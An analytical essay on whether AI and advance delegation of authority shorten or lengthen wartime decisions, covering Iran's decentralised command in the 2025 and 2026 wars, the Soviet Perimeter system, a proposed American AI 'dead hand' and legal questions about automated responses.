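In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held a one-day meeting of 30 specialists in nuclear weapons and AI. One of the main benefits of AI they discussed was more time for the president to decide. According to the resulting report, the promised improvements in decision time and stability "remain untested" against alternatives that might achieve as much with less risk, such as changes in doctrine, reorganisation and simpler technical upgrades. The government also had no agreed way to compare these measures with AI.

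Some workshop participants thought that AI could help lengthen the time for a decision. Others worried that it would shorten it, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions and so speeds up the whole conflict. A workshop cannot settle which effect is larger. But the finding that nobody had compared AI with other ways of gaining time matters for premise 4, because spare communications and rehearsed advisers are the obvious alternatives, and spare communications don't have to be checked for hallucinations.

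The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a second meeting, held in February 2026, at which one panellist argued that a slow response to nuclear escalation can itself calm things down, because it gives diplomats and others time to talk and encourage restraint. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a similar proposal, called "default-to-delay", under which a warning system that receives strange data would slow the process down instead of raising the alarm faster. This would help with a suspicious report during a long crisis, but it would not delay the arrival of a real missile.

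Some military thinkers want to give the enemy less time to decide. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that AI can limit an adversary's choices and leave it fewer opportunities for political intervention. She wants command systems that let people exercise authority at machine speed, but she would keep human approval for decisions that commit a country and risk escalation, which surely include a decision to go to war.

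### Obstacles that AI has not removed

Even with AI, weapons take time to reach their targets. Aircraft took two hours to reach Tehran, and even a nuclear missile needs many minutes. The best way to avoid this delay is to put the weapon next to the target beforehand. Israel did this in June 2025 with drones it had smuggled into Iran, which took agents, vehicles and months of preparation. AI may help to choose where such weapons go, but people still have to get them across the border.

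Leaders can also spread out and hide. A government that fears an AI-assisted strike can easily stop holding its most important meetings in one known building. It can also use decoys and feed false data to the systems tracking it.

Cutting off a whole government from its forces is much harder than killing one leader. Suppose a country has ten ways to get an order to its forces, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all ten is only about 60 per cent. It would be irrational to attack a nuclear power at those odds. The attacker's odds improve if the routes share a weakness, such as the same piece of software, because an attacker who found it could disable them all.

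Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, made a similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at once, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A leader planning a first strike would have as much trouble checking an opaque answer as a leader under attack, and more time to worry about it. Winter-Levy added that the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War but never used the opportunity to attack.

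The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore supports a modest version of premise 3. AI helped two governments find leaders and strike many targets quickly, though nobody outside those governments can tell how much difference it made. Nobody has shown that AI leaves a country unable to decide on its reply if the country still has working forces and a successor to its leader.

### What much stronger AI could change

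Most of these obstacles depend on defenders having time to adapt, and they might not have that time if an adversary has very capable AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest class of American missile submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, an adversary could find a way to defeat such a submarine long before anyone could redesign it.

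Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI might invent methods nobody has thought of, and Lalwani said that a sudden leap in AI capabilities could change the conclusion about deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that AI will make hidden nuclear forces much easier to locate. A country that feared this might feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them, which is the kind of deadline premise 2 depends on. These are forecasts, and Iran's experience is weak evidence for or against them, because Iran had no nuclear weapons, its enemies had been inside its networks for years, and they used the AI of 2025 and 2026.

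Some attacks on nuclear forces would stay difficult even for a very capable AI system. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and that nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network. They also note that seawater limits how far a submarine's sound carries. They think the systems that transmit launch orders might be easier to attack.

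Goldstein and Salib also write that if the United States came to believe AI-guided drones could assassinate the president, it might give launch authority to more people. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. A government could take either step before anyone had the drones, because rivals cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles and will probably disagree about who is ahead.

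## Orders given in advance, and how they worked in Iran

Premise 4 is that authority given in advance meets a short deadline better than the alternatives do. A lot depends on the terms of that authority, since predelegation ranges from a letter in a submarine's safe to a provincial commander with his own stock of drones.

### Five choices in a standing order

Whoever writes such an order has to decide who receives the authority, which weapons it covers, what must happen before anyone uses it, how long it lasts and who can revoke it. The United States, Britain and North Korea have made different choices for their nuclear weapons.

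Eisenhower approved the idea in May 1957, although he disliked having any of it in writing. His officials took until 1959 to finish the detailed instructions, which the US government later declassified. Commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States and, in some circumstances, American forces abroad, but only when they clearly had no time to get a decision from the president or a lawful successor. Their authority ended once they could reach either one. They also had to make sure they were not responding to an accident or false information.

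A new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. This "letter of last resort" stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state. One of the checks, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. In the letter, the prime minister reportedly tells the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or put himself under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

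In September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law giving sole command of the country's nuclear forces to its leader, Kim Jong Un. But if an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made beforehand. It does not specify whether "automatically" refers to a machine, to officers with standing orders, or to both, as in the Soviet system Perimeter. Another article permits nuclear use when an attack on the leadership seems imminent. A year later, the parliament wrote the expansion of the nuclear forces into the constitution.

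| | Eisenhower's instructions | Britain's letters | North Korea's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Seven senior commanders | The commander of a missile submarine | Not stated |
| Weapons | Nuclear weapons under their command | The submarine's nuclear missiles | The country's nuclear forces |
| Condition | An attack, and no time to reach the president | The destruction of the British state | An attack that endangers the command system |
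| Duration | Until contact with the president | Until the prime minister leaves office | No limit stated |
| Who can cancel it | The president | The prime minister | Not stated, presumably Kim |

In each case, the attack that brings the authority into force may also kill or cut off the person who could cancel it.

Submarine commanders acting on the British letters have the least to decide. Unless the prime minister's letter leaves the choice to him, a commander has to judge only whether the state still exists, and he can stay hidden for weeks while he listens for signs of life at home. Eisenhower's commanders might have had minutes to judge both whether the condition in their orders had been met and how to respond. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a serious Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative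 if he could not reach the president, but Kennedy left the instructions in place.

A government can also write a mistake into its advance orders and not notice for years. Until October 1968, American instructions called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of them was responsible. Nobody had ever used the instructions, so officials had time to find the mistake. President Lyndon Johnson then approved a change that allowed a response against one country alone and provided for a conventional reply to a conventional attack.

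### Always and never

Leaders want their forces to always act on an authorized order and never act without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", because measures that help with one goal usually hurt the other. A coded lock stops a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal one if everyone who knows the code is dead. The United States began fitting such locks in the 1960s. British submarine crews can fire without a code from London, so preventing an unauthorized launch depends on their discipline.

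The number of people with authority matters too. Suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack and being able to respond, and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly responding during a crisis in which no attack comes. If these chances are independent:

| People with authority | Chance that at least one can respond to a real attack | Chance that at least one responds to a false alarm |
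|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 31 | 96% | 27% |

The figures are invented, except for 31, the number of regional commands in Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one false report could mislead all 31 commanders at once.

The last column matters more for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. A drone that hits the wrong port may cause deaths and a diplomatic crisis, while a single nuclear missile could cause a catastrophe. A government can therefore accept a higher risk of error with conventional weapons, as Iran did.

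### Provincial commands and named successors

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps is an Iranian military force, separate from the regular army, that controls the country's ballistic missiles. It answered only to Khamenei while he was alive. In 2005 one of its generals, Mohammad Ali Jafari, introduced a doctrine called "mosaic defence", which divides the Guards into 31 commands that can fight on if they lose contact with Tehran. The Guards adopted it because they had watched Iraq's centralised forces collapse in 2003, according to an analyst in Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026). Each command has its own intelligence and weapons, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026).

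Jafari was planning for a ground invasion, in which the provincial commanders would work with a volunteer militia, the Basij, to wear down an occupying army in the mountains and cities. Firing missiles at Israel or at American bases across the Gulf is a different task. Provincial units can in theory decide on their own to launch missiles, according to Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026), but the long-range missiles belong to the Guards' aerospace force, and it is unclear how far its crews take orders from the provinces.

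Iran also prepared to replace its leaders. In February 2026, shortly before the war, Ynet's *amid threat of US war and protests, Khamenei hands Iran's reins* relayed a report that Khamenei had set up four layers of succession for the posts he personally appointed. He had reportedly told senior officials to name up to four replacements each, and given authority to a small circle of aides in case he died or lost contact. After the war began, the deputy defence minister said on television that everyone in the Guards' command structure had named successors three ranks down.

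Naming successors is a form of survivability rather than predelegation, because a successor can make new decisions. Iran used both. Reuters reported that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack because they expected to lose their leaders.

### June 2025: drones after six hours, missiles after eighteen

Iran had been slow to retaliate before. The Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh was assassinated in Tehran on 31 July 2024, and Khamenei met his officials that evening. According to Alfoneh's *The Iran-Israel Conflict According to Foreign Minister Araghchi*, which translates an interview that Iranian television never broadcast, they agreed that Iran must respond. The generals wanted to wait until they could defend the country against a counterattack, and Iran did not attack Israel until 1 October, two months later. When an official later complained that a further strike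 was overdue, Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of the armed forces, replied that he would carry it out once he was sure of the defences.

Israel killed Bagheri in its surprise attack on 13 June 2025. It also killed the commanders of the Guards, their aerospace force and the headquarters that runs wars. Khamenei survived and named replacements for most of them the same day.

Two days before the attack, Iran claimed to have a plan for an "immediate counterstrike" with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Its first response, about six hours after the opening strikes, was to send more than 100 drones, none of which reached Israeli airspace. It fired its first ballistic missiles about 18 hours after the opening strikes, according to Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Iran Update*. These numbered fewer than 100 and came in two waves. The Guards called the operation True Promise III, the same name as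 the strike that Bagheri had been putting off.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said that Iran had replaced its commanders very quickly and begun to retaliate in less than 12 hours. Its drone attacks did begin within that time, but its missile attacks began later.

The deaths of commanders were only part of the reason for the delay. The Institute for the Study of War thought these losses disrupted Iranian decision-making, but it gave more weight to the launchers that Israel had disabled with drones hidden inside Iran. The timing supports this. Someone could order a drone attack after six hours, so a shortage of commanders cannot fully explain why the missiles took another twelve. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, give more weight to the deaths of generals, which they think left Iran's fire poorly coordinated for the rest of the war. They argue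 that Iran had the mosaic doctrine on paper in 2025 but did not fully use it.

### 28 February 2026: missiles after two hours

The attackers timed the 2026 strike to catch Iran's leaders together. *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle* (Landay, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two American sources and a US official who said that confirmation of Khamenei's meeting with his advisers triggered the operation. The attackers had expected the meeting on Saturday evening, but Israeli intelligence found that it would be that morning, so they brought the attack forward. This is compatible with the reported plan for Friday night, since they could have postponed the attack to Saturday evening and then moved it up by half a day.

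The official added that the attack had to hit Khamenei first because he might go into hiding once the bombing began. Senior security officials were in one building of his compound and he was in another nearby, according to The New York Times' *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*. Iran's leaders had prepared for war and named layers of successors, but they gathered in a well-known compound in daylight. An Israeli defence official said the attack still achieved "tactical surprise".

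Williams reports that the missiles hit the compound at about 9:40 a.m. in Tehran (8:10 a.m. in Israel). IDF's *Iran-Israel War 2026* (2026), the Israeli military's running log, records precautionary sirens at 8:15 and the first missiles on their way from Iran at 10:09. Iran therefore replied in about two hours, and Araghchi was right that this was faster than in 2025.

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
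|---|---|---|
| Khamenei | Alive, and able to appoint new commanders | Dead |
| First drones or missiles launched at Israel | After about 6 hours | After about 2 hours |
| First ballistic missiles | After about 18 hours | After about 2 hours |
| Size of the early missile attacks | Fewer than 100 in the first two waves | About 170 on the first day, at Israel and American bases |

The new attacks were quicker but more scattered. Iran fired 20 barrages at Israel on the first day, reportedly of only two to four missiles each, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026). Air defences can cope with four missiles much more easily than with fifty that arrive together. The small barrages could mean that units were firing separately, but they could also mean that Iran was losing its launchers, since American and Israeli forces carried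 out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. On the second day the fire was uneven, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 1, 2026* (2026) suggested that units might be struggling to coordinate large attacks.

### Who decided on the reply

On 1 March Araghchi told Al Jazeera that Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on "general instructions" given in advance, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. If so, nobody in Tehran had to decide to launch the first barrages that morning.

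Iran had made its most serious choice, to attack American bases in Arab countries, long before 28 February. Such attacks would widen the war to half a dozen neighbours, so the choice was itself a decision for war. In the July 2025 interview, Araghchi said he had told regional leaders that Iranian missiles could not reach the United States but could reach the American bases on their soil. He repeated the point to PBS after the war began. Iran struck the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, and Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) reads this as a sign of a plan. The Iranian government had months to consider that plan. Predelegation moved the deliberation to a calmer period, so the speed of the reply on 28 February does not show how long Iran deliberated.

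It is also uncertain whether the first barrages depended on delegated authority. Two hours was enough time for a surviving general to give the order by phone. President Masoud Pezeshkian and the speaker of parliament were alive, and within days the Guards' new commander, Ahmad Vahidi, was attending every high-level meeting, an official told Reuters. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the scale of the barrages implied that the command system was still working.

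Iran had other advantages that it had lacked in 2025. It had watched the United States build up forces nearby for weeks, and it had placed missile launchers along its southern coast. It also had closer targets, since American bases in the Gulf are within range of weapons that cannot reach Israel. None of the accounts of that morning describes anything like the hidden drones that had disabled its launchers in June. Any of these differences could have saved hours. With only two attacks to compare and at least five differences between them, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the advance orders.

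Naming successors in advance may have mattered as much as the authority to fire. In June 2025 Khamenei could appoint new commanders himself. After his death, the constitution gave his powers to a council of three, and the clerics who choose a supreme leader did not name his son Mojtaba until 8 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A son of Iran's late supreme leader is chosen* (2026). Iran therefore fought for eight days without a supreme leader, but successors who had already been named could replace commanders without waiting for a new leader to appoint them. Another country could name successors in advance without letting anyone fire on their own authority.

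### The strikes on Oman

Oman mediated between Iran and the United States until the war began, so Iran had little reason to attack it. On 1 March two drones reached the Omani port of Duqm. One hit housing for foreign workers and injured a worker, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks. Araghchi said the attack was "not our choice" and that he had spoken to Oman's foreign minister, The Jerusalem Post reported. In the same interview he described the units as isolated, and The Soufan Center takes him to mean that units Tehran could not reach had made a mistake.

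This is the clearest public example of advance orders apparently leading to an attack that the government did not want. The evidence is almost entirely Araghchi's word, and he had a motive to blame a unit out of contact, since that is an easy way to apologise to a mediator without giving up the policy of hitting American facilities. The records collected by Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, also include a social media post from the same day reporting that Iran denied the attack. But Araghchi was admitting in wartime that his government did not fully control its forces, which few foreign ministers would do lightly.

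Later attacks on Oman make this harder to accept as a general explanation. By 12 March drones had hit fuel tanks at another port, Salalah. Iran's military headquarters denied responsibility and called the incident "suspicious", according to Shafaq News' *Iran rejects responsibility for Oman port fuel tank attack* (2026). On 28 March two more drones damaged a crane at Salalah and injured a worker. This time Iran's armed forces said they had been aiming at an American support ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Oman Suspends Operations at Key Arabian Sea Port After Drone Strike* (2026). The next day Oman's foreign ministry said no party had claimed responsibility for the attacks on its territory, Arab News' *Oman says no party has claimed responsibility for attacks on its territory* (2026) reported.

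Iranian officials described one attack as an error by isolated units, denied another and defended a third as deliberate. Only the first account suggests that predelegation went wrong, and even in that case the mistake is unclear. A commander might have chosen a target that his instructions did not allow. His instructions might have been so general that Duqm seemed to be a permitted target, perhaps because American ships use the port. Or the drones might have gone astray, which could have happened even under the tightest central control.

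Two other incidents could have had much worse consequences. Turkey, a member of NATO, said on 4 March that it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile in its border region. The next day, Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both in unusually direct terms. If a provincial officer did fire at Turkey, he risked bringing NATO into the war by acting on an order that may never have mentioned Turkey.

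### Trouble in stopping

Officers with standing orders to fire also need to know when to stop. On 7 March Pezeshkian apologised to the neighbouring countries that Iran had attacked. He said that the armed forces had lost their commanders and acted on their own authority, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*. He said they should no longer fire at neighbours unless those countries attacked Iran. Missiles and drones had disrupted Dubai's airport hours earlier, and more were flying towards Gulf states as he spoke.

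The Guards' leaders may have received Pezeshkian's message and disagreed with it. He said that the leadership council had been in touch with the armed forces, but shortly afterwards their spokesman contradicted him by defending the attacks and saying that Iran had hit only countries that gave the United States room to attack. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) described a president with little power over the Guards, who had never answered to him. Pezeshkian then softened his apology after conservatives objected, which suggests that he had lost a political argument that better communications would not have changed.

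The ceasefire of April 2026 raised the same question. In the hours after the announcement, five countries warned of incoming Iranian missiles. The fire stopped and then seemed to resume. Kuwait reported 28 drones and severe damage to three power and desalination plants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026). The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) gives decentralised command as one reason to doubt that all of Iran's forces would stop.

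There are at least two other explanations for the attacks. It was unclear when the ceasefire was due to start and whether it covered Lebanon, where Israel was still bombing. Some of the attacks also look deliberate. ACLED (2026), which collects data on conflicts, describes a coordinated attack on several Saudi energy sites that cut oil output by 600,000 barrels a day, which isolated units would have found hard to organise. ACLED also says that Iran justified its attacks mainly as a response to the fighting in Lebanon. But Iran also denied launching the strikes and accused Israel of staging them, according to The New Arab's *Mapping the attacks on the Gulf since the US-Iran ceasefire* (2026), so its officials were again giving accounts that cannot all be true.

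In June 2025 Iran had also decided in advance when it would stop fighting. By Araghchi's account, the Supreme National Security Council had agreed, with Khamenei's consent, to accept a ceasefire if the enemy asked for one without conditions. At one in the morning a message arrived that Israel was ready to stop at four. Khamenei was out of contact with the council by then, so Araghchi checked with the Guards' commander and others, and announced that Iran would stop firing if Israel did. The arrangement worked within three hours and without the supreme leader, although Araghchi had good reason to stress that Khamenei had approved it. Discussions of predelegation rarely consider the authority to stop fighting, which seems much less dangerous to delegate than the authority to start.

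Delegated command also makes attacks hard for outsiders to interpret. When a missile lands after a ceasefire, the other side has to guess whether the government ordered the launch, failed to prevent it, or is pretending to have failed. A government can exploit this by blaming isolated units for attacks it wanted, but it then finds it harder to convince an enemy that a later attack really was a mistake.

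### What Iran gained

Advance orders and named successors probably both helped Iran keep fighting after Khamenei's death. They also gave the attackers less reason to expect that one strike on Tehran would end the war.

The speed of the first reply seems to have gained Iran less. US Central Command said that the first day's attacks caused no American casualties and little damage to its bases. One missile killed a person in Tel Aviv. Some launch crews did gain from not having to wait for permission, because Israeli aircraft were hitting crews as they loaded their missiles. But Iran's most effective tactic worked slowly. Its attacks and threats kept many merchant ships out of the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the economic damage had raised pressure on President Donald Trump to find a way out. This pressure built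 up over weeks, so Iran could have started a day later with much the same result.

Iran's preparations also failed to deter the United States and Israel from attacking. Newspapers had reported the succession plans six days earlier. The CIA had concluded before the war that hardliners from the Guards could replace Khamenei, two sources told Landay and colleagues. Successful deterrence usually leaves no evidence, so this one failure does not show that advance orders never deter. But premise 5 counts deterrence as a benefit of such orders, and Iran's experience does not support that.

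In late April, after the emergency, Iran still had no undisputed final authority, and commanders of the Guards dominated, according to Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026). The main causes were Khamenei's death and his son's injuries, and the Guards were already powerful before the war. Still, a government that authorizes its officers to fight without further orders should expect some difficulty taking that authority back.

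Iran's advance orders were held by human officers who already expected a war. On 28 February a provincial commander who lost contact with Tehran could turn on a radio, call a colleague or look out of the window to confirm that the country was under attack. With hundreds of strikes in a few hours, there was little chance of acting on a false alarm. The Iranian case therefore tested whether officers with advance orders would act after a real attack on their leaders, which is the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma. It hardly tested the "never" half, which is whether they would hold their fire if they lost contact during a crisis in which nobody had attacked.

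## Machines that begin the response, and the law on them

Iran's officers could check that their country was under attack before they fired. With an automated response, nobody makes that check.

Suppose the condition for responding is an explosion at a naval base followed by thirty minutes without contact with the capital. A fuel depot fire that also burned through a communications cable would meet that condition. A duty officer authorized in advance to respond would probably hear about the fire before the thirty minutes ran out. A machine could allow for the fire only if its designers had anticipated such accidents and given it a way to detect them.

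### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known system of this kind is Soviet, and it may never have been fully automatic. The Soviet Union brought Perimeter into service in the mid-1980s, so that its forces could still receive a launch order after a nuclear attack had destroyed the normal command system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the procedure in roughly these steps:

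1. In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a warning of attack, the political and military leaders confer by telephone and can send a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for such an order.
2. The General Staff, the military high command, waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who are still alive can then order a launch or decide against it.
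3. The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch. The post must first detect nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
4. The reserve post can send its order by firing command missiles, which carry radio transmitters. They broadcast the order directly to the missile silos, bypassing all the commanders in between.

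Strictly, Perimeter is the name of the command missile system in step 4, but many writers use it for the whole arrangement.

American intelligence tracked a test of the command missiles on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a long-range missile, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed that Perimeter existed and was still in service, according to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. The claim that artificial intelligence runs it is unconfirmed.

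Accounts disagree about whether a person or a machine gives the order in step 3. Two Soviet generals contradicted each other. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, gave his account in a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports the account of Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine. The journalist Nicholas Thompson gave another account in an interview carried by KPBS (2009).

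| Account | Who switches the system on | Who orders the launch once the conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Someone, but only in a crisis | Nobody: sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure trigger it |
| Blair | The General Staff | The equipment, while a small crew carries out mechanical procedures |
| Danilevich | Not stated | Not a machine: the Soviets explored an automatic trigger and gave it up as too dangerous and unreliable |
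| Thompson | Someone in the defence ministry | A junior officer in a bunker |
| Podvig | The political and military leaders | Someone in the chain of command, who still has to assess the situation |

The best evidence comes from Podvig, who cites Soviet documents from the 1980s. They show that officials discussed turning on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the enemy that they had done so. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Korobushin may have been describing what the equipment could do. When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied that the system was not on. But it would be on in a crisis, so his answer does not rule out an accidental trigger then.

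The person at the end of the chain may also have little to decide. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review of a history of the arms race, describes "relatively junior duty officers" in underground bunkers who would press the button under certain conditions. These officers add little judgement if their orders are to press it whenever three lights come on, but if they may refuse, they are closer to a British submarine commander whose letter tells him to use his own judgement. Podvig writes that no outsider knows how much freedom they have.

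Thompson argues that the Soviet Union built Perimeter mainly to restrain its own leaders. If a leader sees a possible attack on the radar and believes that nobody could respond after his death, he has about ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can wait to find out whether the radar is wrong. The Soviet Union kept the system secret even from its own arms negotiators. That fits this explanation, since a system that nobody in Washington knew about could not deter an American attack.

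Soviet leaders could wait partly because of Perimeter, but also because they had hardened their silos and planned for heavy losses. In one document Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought the remaining launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand", using AI. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they repeat the case and explain how the system might work. They worry mainly that new weapons leave the president too little time. He might have less than ten minutes to understand an attack and choose a response while aides moved him to safety, and he would never have practised.

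They want the president to go through a range of possible attacks with advisers soon after the election and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match incoming weapons to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a nuclear crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary about the switch. This is close to the idea that Soviet leaders turned down in the 1980s.

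Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has already chosen the responses. But the software would still decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. To guard against mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and any disagreement would bring in a human.

How much this helps depends on whether the algorithms make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes a certain kind of harmless event for an attack one time in 100. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. If all three rely on the same faulty sensor, they could be wrong together close to one time in 100. Separate sensors reduce this problem, and the United States already checks satellite warnings against radar. But no algorithm can be trained on records of a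 real nuclear attack on the United States, because there has never been one.

The automatic mode would also act on weaker evidence than the Soviet procedure. It could respond to weapons still in flight, while the Soviet procedure required nuclear explosions. The sunlight that fooled Soviet satellites in 1983 could not have met that requirement.

Another objection is that an actual attack may not match any of the scenarios, and a president who chose a response in a calm January might not want it three years later. A bad choice can also go unnoticed for a long time, as with the American instructions that called for striking both the Soviet Union and China until 1968. Lowther and McGiffin concede that it may seem implausible for a president to agree to choose in advance. Most governments also seem to dislike the idea. Erskine and Miller find very little inclination anywhere to fully automate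 nuclear decisions, though they accept that doing so could in principle strengthen deterrence.

The most persuasive part of the proposal, having the president talk through the scenarios beforehand, doesn't need the automatic mode. A president who has done this will be better prepared, which is why the study that Congress requested in 2018 recommended yearly exercises. The automatic mode adds something mainly when neither the president nor a successor can give an order in time. The United States can also make that situation less likely by dispersing successors and keeping spare command posts.

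### Automatic replies to cyber attacks

Governments have stronger reasons to automate their responses in conventional conflict. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) thought governments would inevitably use algorithms to help decide whether, when and how to use force. They expected algorithms to make some uses of force more accurate and easier to justify, and others worse.

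Cyber defence has gone furthest in automating its responses, because an intrusion can move faster than a person can react. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, describes a US Defense Department tool that inspects three million packets of data a second to block attacks. Blocking harms nobody outside the network, but the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, reportedly developed or tried to develop a system that would also launch counterattacks on its own.

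An automatic counterattack can easily hit the wrong country, because attackers often forge their addresses or work through other people's hijacked computers. If a counterattack damaged a power station in an uninvolved country, that country's government would have suffered an unprovoked attack. Such an escalation remains hypothetical. Deeks noted in 2020 that very few known cyber operations had caused enough damage to count as a use of force.

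Victims also seldom have much reason to hurry a counterattack. A network has to block an intrusion within seconds, but investigators can then spend weeks establishing who was responsible, and the victim will usually still be able to reply. The exception is an attack that the victim can stop only by disabling the computers it comes from. Even then, cutting those computers off would usually be enough, without physical damage.

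### Uncrewed vessels that meet at sea

Deeks has also imagined how two fleets of uncrewed submarines might start a fight that neither government wanted. Country A's vessels find country B's just outside A's waters, move closer and use active sonar to learn more about them. B's vessels have learned to jam any hostile sonar. A's vessels treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vessels defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink A's vessels.

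Each country had tested its own vessels, but neither had expected them to meet another uncrewed fleet. No single rule in the chain looks especially reckless, and neither side faced a deadline that justified the risk. Navies have some reason to let submarines act alone, because communicating with them under water is hard. But both countries could have programmed theirs to withdraw and report, and would have lost some equipment at most.

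Sinking an uncrewed vessel need not lead to war, because people could still decide what to do next. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The risk of war would be greater if the next few responses were also automatic.

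### Whether Congress keeps a role

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. An early draft would have let Congress "make" war. The delegates changed the word to "declare" in 1787 to leave the president free to repel sudden attacks, according to James Madison's notes. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court held that the president must resist an attack on the country without waiting for Congress. Deeks observes that other countries' constitutions often give their executives similar power.

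This exception makes sense because an attack may leave no time to consult Congress. But a government that automates its response makes the important decision when it writes the conditions and switches the system on, perhaps months before any attack, when Congress would have time to debate it. Urgency therefore gives the president less reason to act alone in setting up an automated response than in ordering a response during an attack.

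A supporter of presidential power could reply that standing defences have always worked this way. Congress pays for missile-defence batteries but does not vote on each interception. That is a good answer for systems that only destroy incoming weapons, but a less convincing one for a system that could attack another country.

In her interview with UVA Law, Deeks says that letting presidents delegate such decisions at all can weaken civilian control over the use of force, produce actions the president did not intend, and hide who really decided. She asks whether Congress may limit these delegations or, failing that, require the president to report them. Many are secret, so Congress may not know they exist.

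Deeks adds in her article on cyber autonomy that influence would shift within the executive. In a slow crisis, diplomats and government lawyers can object to a proposed attack. If the reply is automatic, they can object only while officials are writing the rules, and the defence ministry may write those rules without them. She wants civilian officials from several agencies to insist on taking part, and legislatures to acquire more technical expertise and consider setting limits by law. She doubts that executives will wait long for legislatures.

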